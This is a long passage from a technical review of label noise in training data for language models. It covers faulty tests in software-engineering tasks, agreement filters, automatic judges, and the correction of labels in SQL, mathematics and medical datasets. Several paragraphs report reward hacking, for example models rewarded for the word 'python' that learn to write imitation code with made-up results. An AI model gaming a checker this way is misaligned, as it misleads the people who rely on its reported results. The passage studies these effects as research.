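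| Flawed tasks | Tasks | Groups (approximate) | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 430 | 21 |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 640 | 461 |
| Together | 142 | 1,070 | 482 |

Only 21 of the 482 groups, or 4%, came from tasks that the filter would remove. The other 461 made up 19.5% of all the groups the model learned from. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a set that excluded never-solved tasks, the share from flawed tasks was almost the same, at 19.9%.

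A task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis, shows what the model learns from such groups. The task is to add a warning that one way of passing JSON text to a function will stop working in future. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the sentence the pandas developers wrote. Qwen had solved the task in two of eight attempts, so a filter that drops only tasks it never solved keeps this one.

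In one group during training, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and got the reward, and four others failed only the test that checks the warning's wording. GRPO therefore made the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely. This trained Qwen to reproduce the developers' sentence, which it may have partly remembered from the pandas code. In the six groups on this task with detailed records, 15 attempts failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

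When a never-solved task produces a training signal, that signal can be just as misleading. One issue asks for a function to return its results in pages, but the tests also require this of a second function that the issue never mentions. Across five groups, 30 of the 40 attempts failed only the second function's test. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded, so the model learned to do more than the issue asked. The other four groups had no rewarded attempts and therefore no effect on training.

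Groups from flawed tasks can be harmless, because the tests also reject patches that are broken. To measure how often the faults mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect assertions and retested the failed attempts. They could do this completely for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. There, 30% of the failed attempts now passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with differing rewards contained at least one such attempt. If these tasks are typical, faulty assertions distorted about half of the 19.5%, or roughly a tenth of everything the model learned from. The 19.5% falls to 12.2% if we count only verdicts that both auditing models upheld.

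The 40% and the 4% also depend on the mix of tasks. Zhang and colleagues limited never-solved tasks to 15% of their sample, but 54% of the 1,413 tasks in the pool they sampled from were never solved. If the rates are otherwise the same, dropping the never-solved tasks from the whole pool would remove about 82% of the flawed tasks but only about a quarter of the groups through which they affect training.

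### What training on audited tasks achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original set is the sample described above. The filtered set replaces the original's 77 tasks that were never solved with more tasks that were sometimes solved. The audited set contains only tasks that passed the audit, including 42 with a repaired issue, and matches the original set in difficulty. The fourth set adds new tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches.

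They then tested the models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two test sets built in a similar way from other projects.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |
| Audited, with new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 |

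The audited set outperformed the original one fairly consistently. Its weakest run gained 2.8 points on average, while the best run on the original tasks gained 2.3. The comparison between the original and filtered sets is much less certain, because one filtered run lost 5.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. The experiment therefore suggests that the pass-rate filter is no substitute for checking the tests, since the audited set leads the filtered one by at least 1.6 points whichever run is left out, but it doesn't show that the filter does harm.

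The original tasks seem to do more damage as training continues. On 100 separate tasks, models trained on the original tasks scored 52.5% after 30 steps but fell to 48.0% by step 80, when models trained on the audited tasks scored 53.0%. The main table doesn't show this decline because it uses the version of each model that scored highest on those 100 separate tasks.

The audited set may have succeeded for at least two reasons. It has fewer tests that reject correct patches, and a model can learn to solve its never-solved tasks. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups with differing rewards, compared with 2.6% from the never-solved tasks in the original set. A pass-rate filter discards all never-solved tasks, so some of its disadvantage may come from removing sound ones. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The audited and original sets share only 314 tasks, so other differences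 between the tasks could also have contributed.

The study covers one model, one source of tasks and one training method, with short runs. The test sets also contain faulty tests, which Zhang and colleagues assume affect all the results equally. But training on flawed tasks may make a model better at guessing what developers wrote, which could raise its score on test tasks that reward the same guesses. In that case, the audited set's real advantage would be larger than the measured one.

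The audit costs at least $1.30 per task, which is affordable for a dataset of this size. A cheaper version that doesn't run any patches might do nearly as well, since GPT-6.1 Sol's judgement without running them matched the final verdict on 95% of the tasks. Nobody has yet tested whether training on tasks selected this way works as well.

### When wrong patches earn the reward

The new tests in the fourth set covered 143 of its 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but scores on the two test sets didn't change detectably.

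This is surprising, because earlier experiments had found false positives more dangerous than false negatives. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to the program that checked their answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. But when it accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

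A likely explanation is that the effect of an error depends on whether the model can learn to avoid or exploit it. A model can easily avoid a forbidden format, but it can pass the pandas test only by knowing or guessing the sentence. A single word triggered all the false positives in that arithmetic experiment, whereas wrong patches in SWE-Gym pass for many reasons. Qwen doesn't seem to have learned to exploit them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from the runs without those tests, about 19% of the previously passing patches failed throughout training. The result could differ with a stronger model or a longer run.

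Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a benefit from stricter tests. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three other datasets, and a wrong patch passed the tests on 5,351 of them. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 4,889 tasks with either the old or the new tests. The model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks after 200 steps with the new tests, but never more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the old ones. Each result comes from a single run. Zhang and colleagues may have found no effect because they added tests to little more than a quarter of their tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues chose tasks whose tests were too loose and strengthened the tests of every task in this comparison.

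### When the filtering model is strong

A stronger model's failures are also a good sign of faulty tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from a larger collection in 2024 to exclude faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found.

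| OpenAI's finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% |
| No serious problem | 40.6% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a correct patch that organises the code differently fails before the tests can check what it does.

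Going by the last row, a developer who kept only the tasks that o3 solves consistently would remove about 82 faulty tasks, but also 56 that have no serious problem.

Strong models can also pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. A model trained on a project's later code can reproduce a faulty label from memory, and an agreement filter would then keep the task.

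OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew this advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. Zhang and colleagues used a later, cleaned version.

We can estimate how often strong models pass faulty tests from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the issue and tests of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both models judged that the tests of 117 tasks (23%) would reject some reasonable patch. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of these tasks and 88% of the others.

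These figures can be used in the formula for an agreement filter. If an average system from this group attempted each task once and a developer kept the tasks it solved, about 75% of the tasks would remain. The share of flagged tasks would fall from 23% to about 10%, but nearly a third of the flagged tasks would stay in the dataset. Just over a third of the discarded tasks would be ones that the judges had not flagged.

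An experiment by Aggarwal and Hu gives the flags some support, though a flag does not prove that a label is wrong. They had Claude loosen the suspect requirements, then retested 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. When they made Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, only 29% of the failed patches passed.

The 40% and 4% from SWE-Gym depend on which tasks Qwen3.5-9B could solve, so they don't apply to a strong filtering model, but the reason behind them mostly does. As with the mathematics problems in Guru, a faulty label that a strong model never matches would hardly have affected the training of a much weaker model. The flawed tasks that matter are the ones the weaker model sometimes passes. A strong model will usually pass those too, so a filter that requires only one success will keep them. A strong filtering model still keeps more of the hard but sound tasks than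 a weak one.

### Stricter judges leave less data

Finding faulty tasks that models still solve requires examining the issue and the tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026) compares several automatic judges that do this. The new one, EXLABEL, is a language model that consults notes distilled from earlier human verdicts. An older one, SPICE, follows fixed guidelines. Both discard a task if its issue is too vague or its tests are inadequate.

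The researchers applied the judges, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, to 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, an automatically collected dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base to imitate the attempts that passed the tests. Every training example had therefore passed an agreement filter with DeepSeek as the filtering model. The judges were an additional filter.

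| Judge | Tasks discarded | Successful attempts left | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna without guidance | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with three similar human-judged tasks | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| EXLABEL | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

(The audited version of SWE-Gym that Zhang and colleagues released also has 1,087 tasks, by coincidence.)

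EXLABEL removed more than half of the successful attempts, and the trained model's score rose by almost 12 points. Evidently, an attempt could pass the tests and still be a poor training example. SPICE kept only a quarter of the successful attempts, and its model still scored slightly higher than the one trained on all of them.

SPICE's strictness probably made it reject many sound tasks. On Python tasks that people had already judged, it rejected 29% of the clear issues and 24% of the adequate tests, while EXLABEL rejected 2.5% of the clear issues and 21% of the adequate tests. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, SPICE would discard about 46% of the tasks that have both a clear issue and adequate tests, and EXLABEL about 23%.

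The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5.6 Luna without guidance kept more attempts than any other judge, yet the model trained on them did worse than one trained without a judge. Which tasks a judge discards seems to matter more than how many. Separating the two effects would require one training run on 1,087 randomly selected attempts and another on 582 of the attempts EXLABEL kept. The researchers report neither run, and they give only one score per judge. With 500 test tasks, differences of two or three points between judges could be due to chance, but EXLABEL's lead of more than eight points is harder to explain by chance.

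EXLABEL may also have had an advantage on this test. Some of its notes come from the same human verdicts that OpenAI used to select SWE-bench Verified, so it may have preferred training tasks that resemble the test tasks. This can't explain the whole lead, because the judge in the third row drew on the same verdicts and gained much less.

Judges also disagree about which tasks are faulty. *PAIChecker* compares its automatic judge with SPICE on 644 SWE-Gym tasks. SPICE flagged 143 and *PAIChecker* 281, but only 78 tasks were on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes would have shared about 62. Some disagreement is natural because the judges check for partly different problems, but a dataset cleaned with one judge would still contain many tasks that the other flags.

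Liu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. Their judge accepted 7,500 of the 17,861 tasks, or 42%, after rewriting 1,233 of the issues. A model trained on the accepted tasks did better at all five checkpoints than one trained on 7,500 rejected tasks. This shows that the judge can separate better tasks from worse ones. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering, because a developer who doesn't filter would train on a mixture of both.

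Repairing tasks can recover some of the data that a strict judge discards, and researchers in text-to-SQL and medicine have similarly corrected labels. How well repair works depends on the fault. Liu and colleagues strengthened 92% of the test suites they had found too loose. When tests reject correct patches, the repair must add the missing requirement to the issue without giving away the solution. Only 184 of the 588 repairs that Zhang and colleagues attempted passed all their checks.

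## Text-to-SQL, mathematics and medicine: correcting labels instead of discarding items

An agreement filter produces cleaner labels by discarding items. That is worthwhile only if wrong labels seriously harm training, and in 2025 several studies suggested that they hardly matter in reinforcement learning. If they do matter, a developer can instead correct the labels and keep the items, as researchers have tried with database queries, medical scores and mathematics problems.

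### "Wrong" labels that were right

Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems whose labels were all supposed to be wrong. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, ended within 5 points of the score from training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined those labels and found that at least 16% of them were correct.

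Shao and colleagues used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed from the recorded answer as their wrong labels. They thus assumed, as an agreement filter does, that a mismatch means an error. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems have several valid answers, but the dataset records only one. In other cases the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in another form. For example, a problem may ask whether some fraction equal to 7/13 has a denominator 24 larger than its numerator. If the recorded answer is 28/52, a program will reject "yes".

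Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A program that compares mathematical expressions checked the "wrong" label against this list.
3. GPT-5 judged whether a label that the program had not matched was still equivalent to an answer on the list.
4. Zhu and Kang read 100 random verdicts, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and ran it again. They found no mistakes in the final 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

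They removed 16.4% of the problems, or about 2,500, and kept 12,769.

This procedure does the reverse of an agreement filter, dropping an item when a strong model agrees with the label. If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong label, the set loses a usable problem, but the remaining labels are still wrong, as the experiment requires. An ordinary agreement filter does more harm when it removes an item by mistake, because it discards a sound but hard problem and so adds to self-consistency bias.

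GPT-5 Pro could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a valid answer, which would leave a correct label among the wrong ones. The first sample gives some reason to suspect this, because if only 16.4% of the labels were right, a random sample of 20 would include 8 or more right ones only about 1% of the time. Any correct labels that remain would make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

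### What wrong labels cost

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining wrong labels and, for comparison, on correct ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on problems from the American competition AIME, and 8.5 points lower on problems from another, AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting a final answer in a box.

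These labels are of the active kind because they come from the model's own mistakes. The model reproduced them easily and earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct labels. After training, its first answers were somewhat better than before, but it solved fewer problems when given several tries at each. With only 10% wrong labels, performance fell by 1.5 points, and it fell further as the share rose.

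Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more harm as labels, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This is surprising, because a model will rarely produce most of these numbers. The harm probably arose because only chance matches earned a reward. If one attempt in a group of 16 matches the label, its advantage is about +3.9, so GRPO strongly reinforces whatever led to the guess.

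Zhu and Kang also tested five improved versions of GRPO with 50% wrong labels. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the test sets, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels. One version corrects the reward for a known error rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. But it assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong label rewards the same mistake every time. Two others skip groups in which all rewards are equal, which avoids wasting computation on inactive labels but leaves the active ones in place.

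### Why other studies found more tolerance

Part of the finding by Shao and colleagues still holds, because a model can improve without informative labels. There are at least two explanations for this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to shortcuts that let the model retrieve memorised answers. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, an effect that doesn't depend on memorised test problems. Either way, improvement after training on a filtered dataset doesn't prove that the labels are good, which would take a comparison with better labels.

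The most developed argument for tolerance comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?* They describe a faulty checker with one number:

*J* = share of correct attempts it rewards − share of wrong attempts it rewards

A perfect checker has *J* = 1, and one that ignores correctness has *J* = 0. In the paper's mathematical model of GRPO, the trained model eventually learns the correct answer whenever *J* is above zero, and the checker's errors only slow learning. When *J* is negative, the trained model learns wrong answers.

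Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
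| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs, but collapsed once *J* fell below zero. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

Rad and colleagues flipped each verdict independently, so a correct program that failed once could pass the next time. But a correct attempt never earns a reward under a wrong label. With a wrong label, the first term of *J* is therefore zero, and *J* is minus the share of wrong attempts that match the label. An inactive label has *J* = 0 and an active one has a negative *J*. A dataset with 30% wrong labels combines items from which the model learns normally with others that teach it nothing or mislead it, which is different from having a checker with *J* = 0.7 on every item. Zhu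 and Kang make a similar objection to an earlier study by Lv and colleagues, which also flipped rewards at random.

This objection doesn't apply to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which used the model's own most frequent wrong answers as the wrong labels. When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang, by contrast, measured losses at 20% to 30% and found no safe level. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because a loss of a point or two can still count as "close".

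Much of this tolerance probably comes from the correctly labelled problems. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong, its most common answer at first became correct more often, even on the mislabelled problems. Evidently, what it learned from the correctly labelled problems carried over to the others.

The harm that noise is likely to do therefore depends on how many labels are wrong. Wrong labels have to be dealt with if they are the majority, but if they make up only 5%, a filter that discards a third of the items may do more harm than good, though none of these studies tested that.

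### Correcting database queries by hand

Most of the labels were wrong in a sample from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. Text-to-SQL models translate questions about a database into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Each label is a query written by an annotator, and a model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result. An annotator can easily make a mistake, such as counting orders when the question asks how many customers placed an order in May. That query runs without an error, and its result is even right if no customer ordered twice that month.

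Zhu and Kang reviewed a random sample of 600 training items and corrected the 372 (62%) that needed it. One person proposed each correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the item passed. A third person settled the two remaining disagreements.

They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and on the corrected items. The test set had 498 questions, and an outside team, Arcwise, had already corrected 161 of them. Models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The GRPO version that corrects for a known error rate didn't help consistently here either.

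The formulas for an agreement filter show that it could have saved little. The table uses different assumed probabilities that the filtering model reproduces a correct label (*a*) and a wrong one (*b*).

| Method | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Items left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 228 | 0 | 228 | 0% |
| Filter with *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 | 182 | 37 | 219 | 17% |
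| Filter with *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 | 182 | 112 | 294 | 38% |
| Correction by hand, if free of errors | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0% |

Even a perfect filter would have discarded 62% of the items. The filter in the second row would leave 17% wrong labels here, compared with only 3% in the earlier example. The third row may be more realistic, because many BIRD questions are ambiguous and two wrong queries sometimes return the same result. Correction keeps nearly all the items, though the name of the corrected training file suggests that it holds 588, so about a dozen may have been dropped.

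Zhu and Kang did not train a model on only the 228 items whose original labels were right, so their experiment shows that correcting the labels is better than leaving them alone, but not how much better it is than a good filter. Such a filter would probably hurt training, because it would remove more than half of only 600 items.

### Recomputing medical scores with a model

Correcting labels by hand is slow, especially when it requires a doctor. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a model do most of the work. They examined MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of about 11,000 patient notes, each paired with a question about one of 55 medical scores or measurements. GPT-4 had extracted the relevant values from each note, and scripts had used them to calculate the answer.

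Some of these answers were impossible. One question is about a blood measurement that depends on the patient's albumin level, which the note doesn't give. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken the haemoglobin level for the albumin level, and the label was −2.75. The correct answer is that the measurement can't be calculated.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a tool for running code, calculate each score five times without seeing the original label. The model could also answer "unknown". They accepted a new label if at least four of the five answers agreed, or if three agreed and another was close. This gave new labels for 887 of the 1,047 test items, of which 601 matched the original label to within 5% and 286 did not.

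An agreement filter based on the same answers would have kept only the 601 matching items, or 57% of the test set. Relabelling kept all 887, or 85%. It still left out the 160 items on which Gemini's answers varied too much, and those are probably among the hardest.

Three doctors then calculated the scores for 50 of the items with the largest disagreements, one doctor per item. The new label matched the doctor's score in 37 cases and the original label in 10. The filter would therefore have correctly rejected most of these original labels. But 13 of the 50 new labels did not match the doctor's score, and a relabelling mistake can do more harm than wrongly discarding an item, because it puts a wrong label into the dataset, sometimes in place of a right one. Running the same model five times does little to prevent this if it misreads a scoring rule the same way each time.

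Some of the questions have no single answer. Many notes cover several visits, and the question doesn't specify which one to use. The morphine equivalent of a methadone dose also depends on the guideline. Older American guidance multiplies high doses by 12, and current guidance uses 4.7.

To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 items, one with the original labels and one with Gemini's. The doctors did not review any of these training labels.

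| Test | Original labels | New labels | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 887 test items, graded by Gemini's labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| 50 items labelled by doctors | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 61.6% to 62.3% | 63.0% to 64.2% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 78.2% | 78.4% to 79.2% | 0.2 to 1.0 |

The 8.7-point figure probably overstates the benefit, because Gemini produced both the new training labels and the labels used for grading, and a model trained on Gemini's labels also learns Gemini's tendencies. The 13.5-point figure uses the doctors' labels, but it covers only 50 items, chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed. A more independent test is MedCalc-Bench-Verified, which *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) describes as the maintained successor to the dataset, with corrected labels. The advantage there was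 less than 2 points, though many of the items were also different.

Much of the difference may come from the answer "unknown", which is the new label for 66 of the 887 test items, or 7.4%. The original labels always give a value, so training on them never rewards a model for saying that a score can't be calculated. If one copy missed all of these items and the other got them all right, that alone would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. Recognising missing information is a useful skill in medicine, but a model could not have learned it from this dataset after agreement filtering, because the filter would have discarded every item for which Gemini answered "unknown".

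### Letting the model correct its own labels

Yang and colleagues go a step further with Online Label Refinement, which needs neither people nor a stronger model. The model in training replaces labels with its own answers. For each problem, the method records the most common answer in every round of attempts and the share of attempts that gave it. After the first few rounds, it replaces the label with the current most common answer if two conditions hold:

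- The share has been rising. A straight line through the shares so far must climb by more than 0.05 per round.
- The answer has been stable. It must also be the answer that came first most often in the rounds so far.

Suppose a label is 12, but 15 is the most common answer in each of five rounds of eight attempts, appearing 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 times. Its share of the attempts rises by about 0.09 per round, so 15 replaces 12 as the label. If 15 had appeared six times in every round, its share would not have risen and the label would have stayed at 12.

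To test the method, Yang and colleagues planted errors in the labels of their 800 mathematics problems. Inactive labels were text the model was unlikely to produce, and active ones were wrong answers from the model's current attempts. The table gives average scores on their six test sets; the average before training was 24.8.

| Wrong labels | GRPO alone | With label replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% inactive | 44.5 | 44.9 |
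| 50% inactive | 36.1 | 44.9 |
| 90% inactive | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| 10% active | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% active | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 90% active | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With half the labels wrong, replacement recovered much of the loss, and over 90% of the replacement labels were correct. Ignoring the labels and always rewarding the most common answer gave only 36.9, so the original labels were still useful. With 90% active labels, GRPO alone made the model worse than before training, and replacement only brought it back to about where it started.

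The size of the gain is uncertain. With 50% active labels, the score was 41.9 when the required rise was 0.05 per round, but 35.4 at 0.025 and 36.8 at 0.075. This narrow peak suggests that chance played a part, and so does the lower score of 38.7 with 30% active labels. On a model twice the size, the method added only 1.2 points with active labels and 0.3 with inactive ones.

The method can also entrench a mistake, but it can keep a correctly labelled problem that Mistral's majority rule would remove. In the earlier problem of how many integers have a square between 10 and 50, the answer is 8, but a model that forgets the negative numbers gets 4. If the label is 8, GRPO rewards the attempts that reach 8, so the share of 4s should fall and the label should stay.

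But suppose the label is a typing error, 80. No attempt earns a reward, so the wrong label has no effect on training and nothing discourages the answer 4. If training on other problems makes the model more confident in its usual approach, the share of 4s may rise until the method makes 4 the label. GRPO then rewards the mistake, which makes it more common and helps it keep meeting both conditions.

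The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one, which excludes this case. This is reasonable for most of the planted errors, which don't depend on how hard a problem is. Real labelling errors are probably more common on hard or ambiguous problems, where the model's most common answer is least reliable.

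## Judge training: how far agreement among models shows that a label is right

Online Label Refinement treats an answer as correct if the model keeps giving it. Similarly, developers who build datasets for judge models, which assess other models' work, often ask several models about each label, or one model several times, and take agreement as a sign that the label is right. This works less well the more often models make the same mistakes.

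### ToolPRMBench: three models vote on each label

An agent that uses software tools can fail because of one bad step in a long sequence. A process reward model scores each step, so a search program can abandon a bad attempt early. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents 984 items for testing such models. Each item contains the history of a task, an action labelled correct and a plausible alternative labelled wrong. In one item, the user wants to copy files into a folder. The copy tool only works within the current folder, so the correct action is to change folder first, and the wrong one is to start copying.

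The labels come from two procedures, and both can produce errors. In the first, a model proposes an action at one step of a recorded solution. The action counts as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, although a task can have more than one good next step. In the second, one model attempts the whole task, and another finds the first mistake in each failed attempt and writes a correction. The second model may pick the wrong step or write a bad correction.

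To remove such errors, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the action labelled correct was strictly better than the alternative. They kept an item if all three models answered yes and discarded it if all three answered no. People checked some of the items on which the models disagreed. Li and colleagues don't say what happened to the rest of the disputed items, or how many items fell into each group.

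They then compared 100 random items from the verified results with human judgements and found 96% agreement. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. The sample seems more likely to have come only from kept items. If so, the figure estimates what share of the benchmark's labels are correct, but not how many correctly labelled items the vote removed. Agreement on the kept items could still be 96% even if the vote had discarded half of all the correctly labelled items.

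The models that voted on the labels scored surprisingly low on part of the finished benchmark. GPT-5 chose the action labelled correct in 83% to 87% of items from three of the four source datasets, but in only 44% of items from the fourth, BFCL. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% on BFCL, where guessing would score 50%. Both models should have scored far higher if they had approved all these labels. Perhaps many BFCL items had split votes. Or the voting prompt may have told the models which action was labelled "correct", whereas an agreement filter hides the label. Models readily approve wrong answers they are shown. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) found that a judge model asked once approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers it saw.

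The BFCL labels do follow some pattern. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on other items from BFCL and a second source, and the model matched 86% of the BFCL test labels. It may have learned rules of the tools that GPT-5 overlooked, or to recognise the style of corrections written by a model.

### RankJudge: the hardest pairs have the least reliable labels

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a flaw in a single turn, such as an invented answer or a failure to ask what an ambiguous question means. A judge model gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The label comes from the instructions given to GPT-5.5, so it is wrong if the conversations don't follow them, for example because one contains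 a second flaw. GPT-5.5 was also given the intended labels and asked to check the pairs, and 821 of 1,200 passed.

Twenty-one models then judged every pair. Tang and colleagues dropped the 118 pairs on which all the models were right or all were wrong, and used the judges' results to rate the difficulty of the other 703. They read a random 120 of these and found that 17 (14%) were ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the hardest, so they removed the hardest 5% from the published set. This works like an agreement filter with a panel of 21, because it removes the pairs whose labels the judges were least able to reproduce.

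A training experiment gave results consistent with this. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on equal numbers of pairs from three difficulty bands and tested it on pairs that had passed the human check. The model trained on the easiest 60% scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest 20%, with the middle band in between. Label noise could explain this, but a small model may also learn little from pairs that most judges get wrong, even if the labels are right. The test also probably favoured models trained on the easier bands, because the human check had removed mainly hard pairs. Training on hard pairs with confirmed labels would distinguish between these explanations.

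Choosing easy items gives cleaner labels, but developers need hard items to train or compare strong models. A wrong label makes any item look hard, so the hardest part of a dataset contains the errors along with the most useful examples. Whether the errors outweigh the useful examples varies from case to case. In the mathematics experiments by Gao and colleagues, the benefit of harder problems outweighed any extra noise.

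The 5% cut also changed what the dataset covers. Of the 34 pairs it removed, 23 were about failing to ask for clarification, which was 18% of the remaining pairs of that type. It removed no pairs about invented answers or needless refusals. The cut had some basis, since 11 of the 17 faulty pairs in the human check also concerned clarification, but it leaves fewer examples of a flaw that weak judges seldom recognise. The judges ranked in nearly the same order with and without the hardest 5%.

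### Wrong answers that come back

A developer with only one filtering model can still ask it several times. Three studies from 2026 measured how often a wrong answer returns.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets, three of financial exam questions and one of calculations from company reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rephrasing it, translating it or reordering the options. For each kind of change, they compared the answer to the original with the answers to three altered versions and scored the agreement from 0 to 1.

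| Consistency | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and for 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Consistency is still informative, because inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. Most errors are in the top row mainly because 90% of all answers are. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

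Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also report that a stricter threshold barely helps. Their scoring formula partly explains this. For a multiple-choice question with four answers, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any threshold between 0.6 and 1 requires complete agreement. More answers per question would make the score finer-grained.

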